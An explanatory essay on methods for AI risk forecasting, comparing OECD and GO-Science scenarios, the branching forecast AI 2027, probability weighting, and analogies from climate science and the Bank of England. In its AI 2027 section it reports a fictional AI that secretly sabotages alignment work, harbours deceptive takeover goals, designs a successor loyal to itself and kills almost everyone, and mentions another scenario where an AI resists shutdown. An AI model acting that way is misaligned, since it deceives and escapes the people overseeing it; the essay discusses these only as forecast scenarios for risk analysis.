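GO-Science recommends three exercises. In "backcasting", officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the second, they imagine a shock, such as the failure of a safety check that everyone trusted, and ask whether their plans would still work. The third, stress testing, is the most similar to risk reporting. Officials test a proposed policy against all five scenarios and ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to change now. They prioritise actions that work in more than one scenario.

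Suppose a department plans to let AI recommend decisions on benefit claims as long as an official approves each one. The plan could work in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, where people still check AI's work periodically, and in Augmented Growth, where they remain involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, people overrule AI less and less, and in Take-Off they almost always approve recommendations that they struggle to understand, so the official's approval would offer little protection. The department could keep the plan and also measure how often officials overrule the system. A steady fall could be an early sign that the safeguard was failing, but it could also mean that the recommendations were improving, so the department would need to check a sample of decisions independently.

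GO-Science encourages departments to adapt the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care treated highly capable AI as a given and tested its plans only against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It argued that the important question was how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. This saves effort, but the department cannot tell which of its plans would waste money if AI progressed more slowly than expected.

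### Why the probabilities would not add up to one

The branches used to calculate an overall risk figure must cover every possible answer without overlapping, and neither set of scenarios does both. Hobbs and colleagues say their scenarios leave out some possibilities, such as AI advancing rapidly until 2027 and then levelling off. GO-Science says its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will contain elements of each and may move from one to another.

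If a set of scenarios leaves out some futures, the scenarios' probabilities should add up to less than 100%, and the author has to estimate the remainder. If scenarios overlap, the total can exceed 100%, because the same future counts more than once.

Whether the OECD's set omits the path that levels off in 2027 depends on how one defines a scenario. Four doublings at the old pace would take 28 months, until about the end of 2027, and would bring the length of software tasks to 37 hours. If progress then stopped, the task length in 2030 would be close to the two days in the "slows" scenario. If a scenario is defined by where AI stands in 2030, the set includes this path. The two paths still differ for a risk estimate, because on the path that levels off in 2027 the world would have lived with that level of AI for more than two years by 2030, and harm can accumulate during that time.

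GO-Science has to trade off keeping its five scenarios distinct against covering more of the possible futures. If each scenario means exactly its listed scores, the scenarios cannot overlap, since no future can score both 1 and 5 for capability. But six scales with five scores each allow 15,625 combinations, and the five scenarios would cover only five of them. Officials therefore have to treat each scenario as a region around its scores, and those regions overlap.

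Both sets of scenarios can be defended as tools for testing plans, not for calculating risk. A plan that fails in one plausible future has a weakness, whether or not the scenarios overlap. This is a good defence against the criticism that they overlap, since overlap at worst wastes some effort. It is weaker against the criticism of leaving out possible futures, because a plan can pass every test and then fail in a future that no scenario describes.

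An author who needs an overall figure can divide the future along one measurable quantity. For example, the branches could be software tasks of up to 2 days in mid-2030, from 2 to 24 days, and above 24 days. Every outcome then belongs to exactly one branch, as long as someone can still measure the quantity. The scenarios can illustrate what life in each branch might be like, and the report should make clear that each scenario is only one of many possibilities within its branch.

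### When events overtake a branch

In the OECD's scenario where progress stalls, AI in 2030 can manage software tasks of about four hours. According to GO-Science, METR's figure for task length had already reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper. The growth from 137 minutes to 12 hours took about six months, whereas the assumptions behind the OECD's "continues" and "accelerates" scenarios imply 15 to 17 months.

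GO-Science cautions that the measure covers particular tasks at partial reliability and doesn't show that AI is equally independent on other tasks. But the gap is large, and METR's later estimate that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 supports the same conclusion. The stall that Hobbs and colleagues described, in which the best systems of 2030 are much like those of 2025, has not happened in software.

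AI progress could still have stalled outside software. One variant of the stall scenario allows for better coding and mathematics that don't carry over to other work, and the other allows for agents that handle complex software tasks but lack creativity and social skill. AI completing longer software tasks doesn't rule out either variant. To rule them out, a report would need evidence from work whose quality is hard to check automatically, such as planning a project or negotiating. New scores on all nine OECD scales would also help.

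AI progress could still stall in 2027 or 2028 if investment collapses or present methods reach their limits. AI would then level off well above where it was in 2025, so an author should keep the stall scenario but start it from what AI can do now instead of the old level. The "slows" scenario needs the same revision. Its two-day level is only two doublings above 12 hours, and AI would reach it by about April 2027 even at the old pace of seven months per doubling.

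GO-Science made this kind of change between its two editions. Its lowest scenario in 2023 was "AI Disappoints". The nearest equivalent in 2026 is "Slow Burn", in which progress slows only after 2028, and even the lowest capability score describes AI substantially better than that of 2026. An annex matches the old scenarios to the new ones and explains the differences. It also records that GO-Science merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into "Take-Off" because the two overlapped. This helps readers see whether GO-Science removed a scenario because events had made it implausible or only because it overlapped with another.

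A risk report can go further by setting a trigger, an observation chosen in advance that prompts a stated action or a review. For the OECD's stall scenario, the trigger might have been two models from different developers completing eight-hour software tasks on a test that is not saturated. Requiring two models guards against one lucky result. Choosing the trigger in advance makes it harder for an author to drop an inconvenient branch or keep a familiar one.

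If the branches have probabilities, an observation that rules one out is also evidence about the others. Suppose an author defined the four speeds to cover every outcome without overlap, and gave stalling, slowing, continuing and accelerating progress probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Removing the stall and scaling up the rest would give 44%, 44% and 11%, but this ignores how likely the observation was under each remaining speed. Suppose the author thinks a 12-hour result by February 2026 had a 10% chance if progress was slowing, 30% if it was continuing and 60% if it was accelerating. Multiplying each original probability by the matching chance, and scaling the results to add up to 100%, gives about 18% for slowing, 55% for continuing and 27% for accelerating.

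| Branch | Before | Chance of the result | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Slows | 40% | 10% | 18% |
| Continues | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| Accelerates | 10% | 60% | 27% |

These numbers are invented, but the order of the effects is not specific to them. Fast progress makes the fast branches more likely, so an author who only deletes the slowest branch will understate the probability of the fast ones.

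The report should also keep a record of the retired branch, with the date and the evidence, so that someone can restore it if the measurement turns out to be wrong. The scenario team then needs to repeat its stress tests. A policy that the team rejected only because it failed in the old stall scenario may now be worth adopting. A policy that the team judged safe in the slowest branch has to pass again at a higher level of capability.

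## What does a branching forecast add to a set of scenarios?

The OECD and GO-Science scenarios are separate accounts of 2030. An official can compare them, but they don't show when or why the world would move from one path to another. A branching forecast follows one path up to a stated point, then gives a separate path for each possible answer to an open question. Because the paths share the same past, the author has to say when they split, what causes the split and how anyone could tell which path the world has taken.

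*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a widely read example. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month until October 2027, then gives two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the forecast.

### One path, then two

In the story, OpenBrain's AI speeds up the company's progress on algorithms by 50% in early 2026. Chinese spies steal one of its models in February 2027, and in March a new model overtakes the best human programmers. By September, a model called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person.

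Then two warning signs appear. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks, as if the model had been sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover that the task doesn't call for. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, and the government and the company form a joint committee, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

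| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's decision | Keep using Agent-4, by 6 votes to 4 | Slow down for a few months |
| The next American AI | Agent-4 designs it to serve Agent-4 | OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI |
| Is that AI aligned? | No | Yes, though OpenBrain can't be sure |
| Is China's AI aligned? | No | No |
| Outcome | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | Humans remain in control |

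The story therefore gives a date (October 2027), a cause (the committee's decision) and a sign (whether OpenBrain goes on using Agent-4). An official can see from GO-Science's scores for Augmented Growth and Take-Off how different those two futures are, but can't identify from the scores alone the event that would lead to either one.

The sign is less useful to outsiders than to the committee. In the race ending, OpenBrain officially says it is adding safety measures, so the public could easily mistake the race for the slowdown. A risk report for a regulator would need a sign the regulator can check, such as an outside inspector's confirmation that the company has shut the model down.

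### A choice question with chance questions inside it

The two endings differ on a choice question, whether to slow down. The committee also faces a chance question, whether Agent-4 is misaligned, and in both endings it is. The forecast therefore omits two of the four possible combinations, those in which Agent-4 is not misaligned.

| | Agent-4 is misaligned | Agent-4 is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using it | Race ending | Not written |
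| Slow down | Slowdown ending | Not written |

The missing column matters because the committee has to vote without knowing whether the alarm is true. Some researchers and executives tell it that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. To weigh that argument, the committee needs to know what the country would lose by slowing down if the alarm is false, and neither ending shows this.

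The slowdown ending also depends on a chance question, whether a few months are enough to build an aligned AI. In the story, they are. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team had tried to write a good ending for a world in which a few months were not enough, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic because it needed too much geopolitical luck. He agreed with the interviewer that humanity is luckier in the published version than it should expect to be.

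Comparing the endings therefore exaggerates what the committee's vote can achieve. Suppose racing with a misaligned Agent-4 always ends in disaster, and a short slowdown has a 40% chance of fixing the problem. Slowing down would then cut the risk from 100% to 60%, but going by the two endings alone, it would appear to cut the risk to zero. The 40% is invented, but the comparison would exaggerate the benefit at any figure below 100%.

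The authors say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They wrote it by starting from the same point and asking what would most likely leave humans in control. They endorse the decision to slow down, but not many of the other decisions in it.

### What the probabilities apply to

Lifland told AXRP that on the most important points of the story, such as timing, misalignment and the government's involvement, the team wrote what it thought most likely. It then filled in details that it knew were individually unlikely, so the story is not a prediction that all of it will happen. For example, he recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops.

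If a story has ten such details, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten come true is only about 11%.

Always choosing the most likely event would create a different problem. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event that has a 3% chance of happening in any month. A story that takes the most likely course each month will never include it, but the chance of at least one such event in the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Such a story is therefore too calm overall. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably still had too few drastic events.

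The year in the title was the authors' mode, the single most likely year for AGI, and their medians were later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is an even chance. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and there is an 82% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least this quickly.

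A risk report that borrows this structure should give probabilities for the branch point instead of the whole story. The chance of an ending is

P(ending) = P(the world reaches the branch point) × P(that answer, given that it does)

Suppose an outside forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer will find warning signs like those in the story by some date, and a 60% chance that it will carry on anyway if it does. The race path then has a probability of 18% and the slowdown path 12%. There is a 70% chance of not reaching the branch point by that date, and the report has to describe those futures too.

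Such futures aren't necessarily safer. *AI 2027* describes it as very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4's sabotage. In that case no committee would vote, and Agent-4 would go on to design its successor.

### When the dates move

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces how two authors' median dates for AGI have changed, where AGI means AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Critics have often pointed out that the authors' dates keep moving later.

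| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence now forecast for 2034. The AI Futures Project objected that this article and others had compared the old mode with a new median-based estimate, a comparison that makes a forecast seem to move later even if nobody has changed their mind. It added that the new figure came from a model using Lifland's settings, although articles attributed it to Kokotajlo.

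The objection to the newspaper's method is fair, but the forecasts did move later. If a bare year means the middle of that year, as the group assumes, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later between publication and January 2026, and Lifland's about three and a half. The newspaper's figure of three years was close, even though it came from the wrong comparison.

The story kept its dates because changing them was hard. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by publication, but Lifland told AXRP that shifting the events by a year or two would have taken a great deal of work. In a branching forecast each event depends on the ones before it, so a change near the start affects everything after it. An author can reduce this problem by dating most events relative to others, such as "within six months of AI automating all coding", and will then have to rewrite only one date if the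 forecast for coding changes.

Fixed dates do let people check the shared path long before the branch point. In 2026 the blog Second Thoughts took issue with a figure of 65% for how well events were keeping up with the story, arguing that it mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The blog noted that the story's authors, by their own estimate, had found AI's boost to research to be only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. A reply on the blog said that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the story's figure. The boost to research is the better guide to whether the world is approaching the branch point, because in the story that boost produces Agent-4. Revenue matters mostly as indirect evidence of what AI can do.

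The forecasts changed direction during 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described the group's timelines as only slightly shorter. The group changed them drastically less than three months later.

### The November 2026 forecasts and their condition

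The main reason was METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, along with its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

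All the update's authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning roughly AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. The authors' probabilities that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. A 50% probability puts the median at the end of 2027, close to Kokotajlo's median in 2024.

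These forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. Whether that holds depends on people's choices, so the forecasts suit readers who could bring about a slowdown. Other readers who want an overall figure have to include the branch in which a slowdown happens. For example, a pension fund might think a substantial slowdown is 30% likely and would reduce the chance of such AI before 2028 from 50% to 10%. Its overall figure would then be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%.

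Lifland and colleagues reached their dates for the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of their AI-assisted productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
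| Keep only the model's runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method works like the updating of the four speeds in the previous section. The authors run the model many times to produce possible futures, discard the runs that don't match METR's estimate, and take the new date from the rest. But with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4 runs in 100 would match. A model that gives the present such a low probability may also be wrong about what comes next, and the authors looked for the fault without reaching a firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods rely heavily on METR's and Anthropic's figures for a single company.

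Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### How much difference does a delay make?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. This raised the question of whether the delay was the kind of slowdown the November forecasts had excluded.

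The group's modelling, reported in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. The estimated postponement is about 5% to 7% of the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

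Amodei also proposed a waiting period, during which a developer could not use a significantly better model to improve later ones. This has a larger effect, because every new generation must wait before helping to build the next. Lifland expects a 14-day wait, if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of AI research by about 2 months and that of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These longer delays assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these estimates are medians of wide distributions.

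A branching forecast handles a choice better than the two endings of *AI 2027* do. Each option has its own forecast, and the options differ only in the decision, so a board or a legislature can see what a stricter rule would achieve.

The estimates cover only when capabilities arrive. Amodei said the six-week delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and if that work succeeds, it could make the model safer without changing the date by more than a few days. A report that gave the 2 to 3 days as the whole benefit would leave out the delay's main purpose. Lifland objects more broadly that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, far more than the few months that save humanity in the slowdown ending.

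### The branches that nobody wrote

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience and a critic of *AI 2027*, compared it to a Netflix thriller, according to The Independent. The comparison reflects a reasonable worry that one vivid path makes readers overlook the others. Mowshowitz, who takes the forecasts seriously, also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility.

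The authors reply that vague claims are hard to dispute, whereas a concrete story lets people say where they disagree and check later who was right. Lifland told AXRP that they included two endings partly because a single one might have made them seem too confident. But both endings share every date up to October 2027, so they don't show how uncertain the timing is. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. A separate note says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which gives a range of about ten weeks to five years. Readers who remember only the story will come away with far too narrow a range.

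*AI 2027* leaves most possible branches unwritten. Its team explored many others and offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and some people have written their own. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind, and its Agent-4 resists being shut down. In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which, unlike *AI 2027*, is openly a recommendation. In it, the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

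Writing more branches in full takes a lot of work. *AI 2027* took more than a year, with three people working on it full time by the end. A risk report can instead write out the two or three branches that would most change its readers' decisions, and give each of the others a line stating its condition, its earliest sign and its likely effect on the risk. One candidate branch is a future in which the AI that automates research still reasons in readable English. *AI 2027* says that this would make misalignment much easier to notice and its story more optimistic. Developers could see early on whether the AI still reasoned this way.

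The future in which nobody catches the sabotage is harder to include because it has no early sign that could serve as a trigger. To people inside the company, it would look the same as a future in which the AI was aligned, so the report has to count it in the estimated risk even when no test finds a problem.

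## Should the scenarios carry probabilities?

The AI Futures Project puts percentages on its forecasts and revises them in public, while the OECD and GO-Science put none on their scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues attribute the OECD's decision to "the uncertainty regarding future AI trajectories". GO-Science treats likelihoods as out of scope and argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe*, which looks three years ahead, includes probability assessments and invites readers to comment on them.

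GO-Science's argument is too sweeping. METR's measurements of task length have already made it implausible that AI's software abilities will stall at their 2025 level. More data won't settle every question about 2030, but they can make some answers much less likely, and a probability is one way to record that.

### The case against

Estimating the probability that AI progress accelerates by 2030 requires a model of what drives progress, and experts don't agree on one. Even with its most aggressive settings, the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group later inferred from METR's estimates. Other models would have given different probabilities, and few readers could have judged which to trust.

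A probability can also seem more reliable than it is. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic et al., 2004) warns that people tend to take any probability distribution as a true guide to what will happen. It adds that analysts who think their job is to reduce uncertainty may understate it, or concentrate on whatever they can measure most precisely. Averaging forecasts doesn't solve the problem. In the conditional trees study, superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and experts put it at 16.8%. The midpoint, about 8.5%, is far from what either group believed.

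The odds of a choice are of little use to the people making it, and publishing them may change what other people do. If a government read in a report that developers were 80% likely to pause, it might stop pressing them to, which would make a pause less likely. Publishing the odds that an existing model has a capability, however, doesn't affect whether the model has it.

### The case for

Anyone who acts on a set of scenarios weights them, even if they don't write the weights down. Lempert and colleagues are sceptical of consensus probabilities, but they report their opponents' main argument that if experts don't offer odds, decision-makers will make their own, politically motivated estimates.

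Those estimates can be far off. In the invented example of a dangerous capability, the overall risk was 1.08%, but a reader who saw only the two branches, with risks of 5% and 0.1%, and treated them as equally likely would get 2.55%.

GO-Science's advice to prioritise actions that work in more than one scenario can lead officials to treat the scenarios as equally likely. Only one of the five, Take-Off, has very fast progress, so an official who counts the scenarios in which an action works gives very fast progress a fifth of the weight, although GO-Science never estimated its chance at 20%.

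Scenario authors also judge likelihood when they choose which futures to include, though they judge only whether each one is likely enough to keep. Hobbs and colleagues keep all four speeds of progress because the evidence is too weak to discount any of them. They would have left out a future they considered impossible.

Both sides accept that somebody has to judge the odds, but they disagree about whether the experts' odds would be better than the reader's. That depends on the question. An evaluator who has spent weeks testing a model knows much more than a minister about whether it has a dangerous capability, so even the evaluator's rough odds are worth having. The same evaluator may know less than the minister about whether governments will agree to a treaty.

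### The climate dispute

Climate scientists have argued over this question for 25 years. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. The researchers who wrote them argued that nobody could say how likely any of them was. In 2001 the IPCC projected 1.4°C to 5.8°C of warming by 2100 and gave no probabilities within that range.

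Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in the journal *Nature* that May. A 1% chance of nearly 6°C of warming calls for a different response from a 25% chance, and governments couldn't tell from the range how likely that much warming was. Schneider argued that if the scenario authors would not estimate the odds, people who knew less would do it for them.

Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences are based on repeated experiments, and that nobody can rerun a century of economic history to see how often emissions rise.

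Nakicenovic then joined Lempert in writing the 2004 essay, which treats climate sensitivity and emissions separately. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is a physical quantity. Researchers had estimated a probability distribution for it by comparing a climate model with temperature records since 1856. The distribution was much wider than the range the IPCC's experts had given. They considered such estimates valuable, but less convincing for emissions, because the social and economic forces behind emissions depend on one another and may change over time. The 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th.

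This division applies fairly well to AI. Whether a model can do a research engineer's job is more like climate sensitivity, and whether companies will race or slow down is more like emissions.

In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith, two specialists in energy and climate policy, criticized the scenarios for another reason. They drew on psychological research showing that most people find a story more probable as it gains detail, although each added detail makes it less probable. A detailed story also makes it harder to imagine other routes to the same outcome. Morgan and Keith concluded that detailed scenarios without probabilities tend to make people overconfident. They recommended projections designed around what a particular decision-maker needs to know.

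Their criticism is also a reason not to give each story a probability, since an accurate probability for a story as detailed as *AI 2027* would be close to zero. A probability makes sense only for a range of outcomes, such as AI completing software tasks of more than 24 days by mid-2030.

### How the highest scenario became "business as usual"

As Schneider had predicted, readers supplied their own odds, and Schneider did too. In *The worst-case scenario* (2009), Schneider recalled that the scenario authors could not agree on which future was most probable and had called them all "equally sound". But the same essay describes the scenario that relies most on fossil fuels as business as usual, which implies that it will happen unless somebody intervenes.

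This happened again, on a larger scale, with the next set of scenarios. Around 2011 climate modellers adopted four standard pathways for greenhouse gases. The highest, RCP8.5, leads to roughly 5°C of warming by 2100. Many researchers, journalists and officials came to call it business as usual. In *Nature* in 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out that its designers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. The pathway would require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. They thought existing policies put the world on course for about 3°C of warming.

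When a study of flooding or crop failure uses only the highest pathway, readers who mistake that bad case for the expected one will overestimate the likely damage. Hausfather and Peters also warned that exaggerating the likelihood of extreme outcomes can make the problem seem harder to solve than it is.

The episode supports Schneider's view that readers don't stay neutral when scenarios come without likelihoods. It is weaker evidence for exact probabilities, because Hausfather and Peters asked only that people who use the highest pathway clearly label it as an unlikely worst case. That label would have prevented most of the confusion without giving a number. An exact probability from 2011 would also have needed revising as solar power became cheaper and the prospects for coal declined.

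Departments could likewise give GO-Science's Take-Off scenario too much weight or too little. One might treat it as the default because it is the most dramatic, and another might ignore it for the same reason.

### Sea level and the unknown behaviour of ice

The IPCC faced a similar problem with sea level in its 2021 assessment. Scientists could model much of the future rise reasonably well, including the parts caused by expanding seawater and melting glaciers, but they understood some ice-sheet processes in Antarctica and Greenland much less well. For example, floating ice shelves might break up earlier than expected, and the tall ice cliffs this exposes might then collapse under their own weight.

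The IPCC published a likely range for the rise in average global sea level, compared with 1995–2014, under each emissions scenario. It also published a separate high outcome for the very high emissions scenario.

| Emissions | Outcome | By 2100 | By 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Likely range | 0.28–0.55 m | 0.37–0.86 m |
| Intermediate | Likely range | 0.44–0.76 m | 0.66–1.33 m |
| Very high | Likely range | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.98–1.88 m |
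| Very high | Cannot be ruled out | Approaching 2 m | Approaching 5 m |

In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The IPCC had medium confidence in the likely ranges and low confidence in the high outcome. It said it could not rule out the high outcome because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets.

The IPCC had good reason to report the likely range and the 2-metre scenario separately. To merge them into one range, it would have needed a probability for rapid ice collapse, and it had no agreed basis for one. A range wide enough to include 2 metres would also have hidden how much scientists know about the other causes of sea-level rise. But if the IPCC had published only the likely range, the designer of a flood barrier might have taken 1.01 metres as the upper limit. With both, the designer can build for 1 metre and leave room to raise the barrier later.

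In the table, the IPCC treats each of three kinds of unknown differently. It gives no probability for the emissions scenarios, which depend largely on what governments choose. It gives a probability range for the processes that scientists can model. It describes a specific bad outcome for the poorly understood ice processes, without giving a probability.

An AI risk report can likewise assign no probability to the developer's decision, give a range for the chance that a model has a certain capability, and separately describe the scenario in which a model sabotages research and nobody notices.

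Because the 2-metre outcome is reported separately, without a probability, readers can't tell whether its chance is 10% or 0.1%. It also assumes very high emissions as well as rapid ice loss, so it isn't a worst case for the world as a whole. Quoting "2 metres by 2100" without the emissions scenario repeats the mistake people made with RCP8.5.

### The Bank of England's experiment

The Bank of England has tried several combinations of probabilities and scenarios in quick succession. For many years its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, has shown the uncertainty in its inflation forecasts with "fan charts", in which shaded bands spread out from the central forecast, each representing a given probability.

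The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after a run of unusually large errors. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) advised the Bank to eliminate the fan charts. He judged that they had "weak conceptual foundations", attracted little public attention and added little to what the Bank could say more directly.

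Bernanke made two separate recommendations. He wanted the Bank to replace its fan charts mainly with a section that describes the risks in words and shows the Bank's past errors. He also wanted it to publish selected scenarios alongside its central forecast. These can help the committee decide how much "insurance" to take out against a bad outcome, for example by setting interest rates higher than the central forecast alone would justify. A scenario shows how bad the outcome would be, but the committee still has to judge how likely it is.

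The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. Yet Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) announced in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the fan charts would stay "for now". The Bank would base them only on its past forecast errors, and the committee would express its view of the balance of risks in words instead of adjusting the charts. The Bank thus kept the probabilities based on a statistical record and dropped those based on judgement. No AI forecaster has a comparable record of errors for events such as the automation of research.

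The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* combined a central projection with scenarios in November 2025 and February 2026. After war in the Middle East drove up energy prices, the Bank presented three scenarios in the April 2026 report and did not designate any of them as its central projection.

| April scenario | Peak oil price | Peak inflation | Inflation in spring 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
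| A: short shock, weak demand | $108 | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| B: longer shock | $108 | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| C: severe and lasting shock | $130 | Over 6% | 5.6% |

The Bank gave no probabilities, but it noted that energy prices in Scenario C were in the upper tail of the range implied by options, contracts whose prices reflect the odds traders put on future energy prices. A careful reader could infer that traders thought prices that high were unlikely.

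The Bank also calculated how interest rates might respond in each scenario under some simple rules, but warned that the rules assume everyone knows which scenario will unfold. The committee had to set one interest rate without knowing that. It voted 8–1 to hold the rate at 3.75%, and left its members to explain in the minutes how they had taken the scenarios into account. Because the scenarios had no probabilities, each of the nine members had to decide how much weight to give them, and could do so differently.

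The central projection had returned by July, when the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) described the risks to inflation as "tilted to the upside". The November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) included a central projection with two scenarios, one for higher inflation and one for weaker demand. Former members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee still defend the use of scenarios, according to Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*.

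In November the Bank expected inflation of about 5% by the middle of 2027, close to the 5.6% in Scenario C, April's severe scenario, and well above the other two. Anyone who had ignored C because it was in the tail would have been badly prepared. But C also assumed that higher energy prices would feed strongly into wages and other prices, and by November the Bank had seen little sign of this. None of April's scenarios combined very high energy prices with weak knock-on effects. Separate probabilities for energy prices and knock-on effects might have revealed that gap, but a single probability for C would not have filled it. We can't tell from one episode whether a low probability for C would have been wrong in April, because unlikely things sometimes happen.

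### The middle ways

An author who distrusts a single probability can still give readers some guidance. The table applies four methods to the invented example, with the risks in the two branches fixed at 5% and 0.1%.

| What the author gives | Overall risk | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| One probability for a yes: 20% | 1.08% | Any sense of how unsure the author is |
| A range for a yes: 10% to 40% | 0.59% to 2.06% | A single figure to compare with other risks |
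| A rank order: a no is likelier | 0.1% to 2.55% | How much likelier a no is |
| No weights | 0.1% to 5% | Any guide to which branch to expect |

A range shows disagreement or ignorance that a single number would hide. The author has to explain what its ends mean, since 10% to 40% might be the most extreme opinions in a group or the limits of what one person finds reasonable. Readers may also take the midpoint, 25%, as the real estimate. Ranges widen quickly when an author combines them. If the risk in the "yes" branch ranges from 1% to 5%, the overall risk runs from 0.19% to 2.06%, an almost elevenfold difference.

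Experts may agree on which branch is likelier even if they can't agree on a figure, and a rank order is sometimes all that a decision needs. Lempert and colleagues give the example of a climate policy that beats another whenever climate sensitivity is more likely to be above 3.5°C than below it. Other decisions have a different break-even probability, such as 5%, and then knowing that a yes is less likely than a no doesn't help.

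Rankings also become less informative towards the bottom of the list. If the branches don't overlap, the second most likely has a probability of at most 1/2, the third at most 1/3 and the fourth at most 1/4. If an author ranked "accelerates" third of the OECD's four speeds, its probability could be anything from zero to 33%. Readers who took third place to mean "negligible" would be making the opposite mistake to those who misread RCP8.5.

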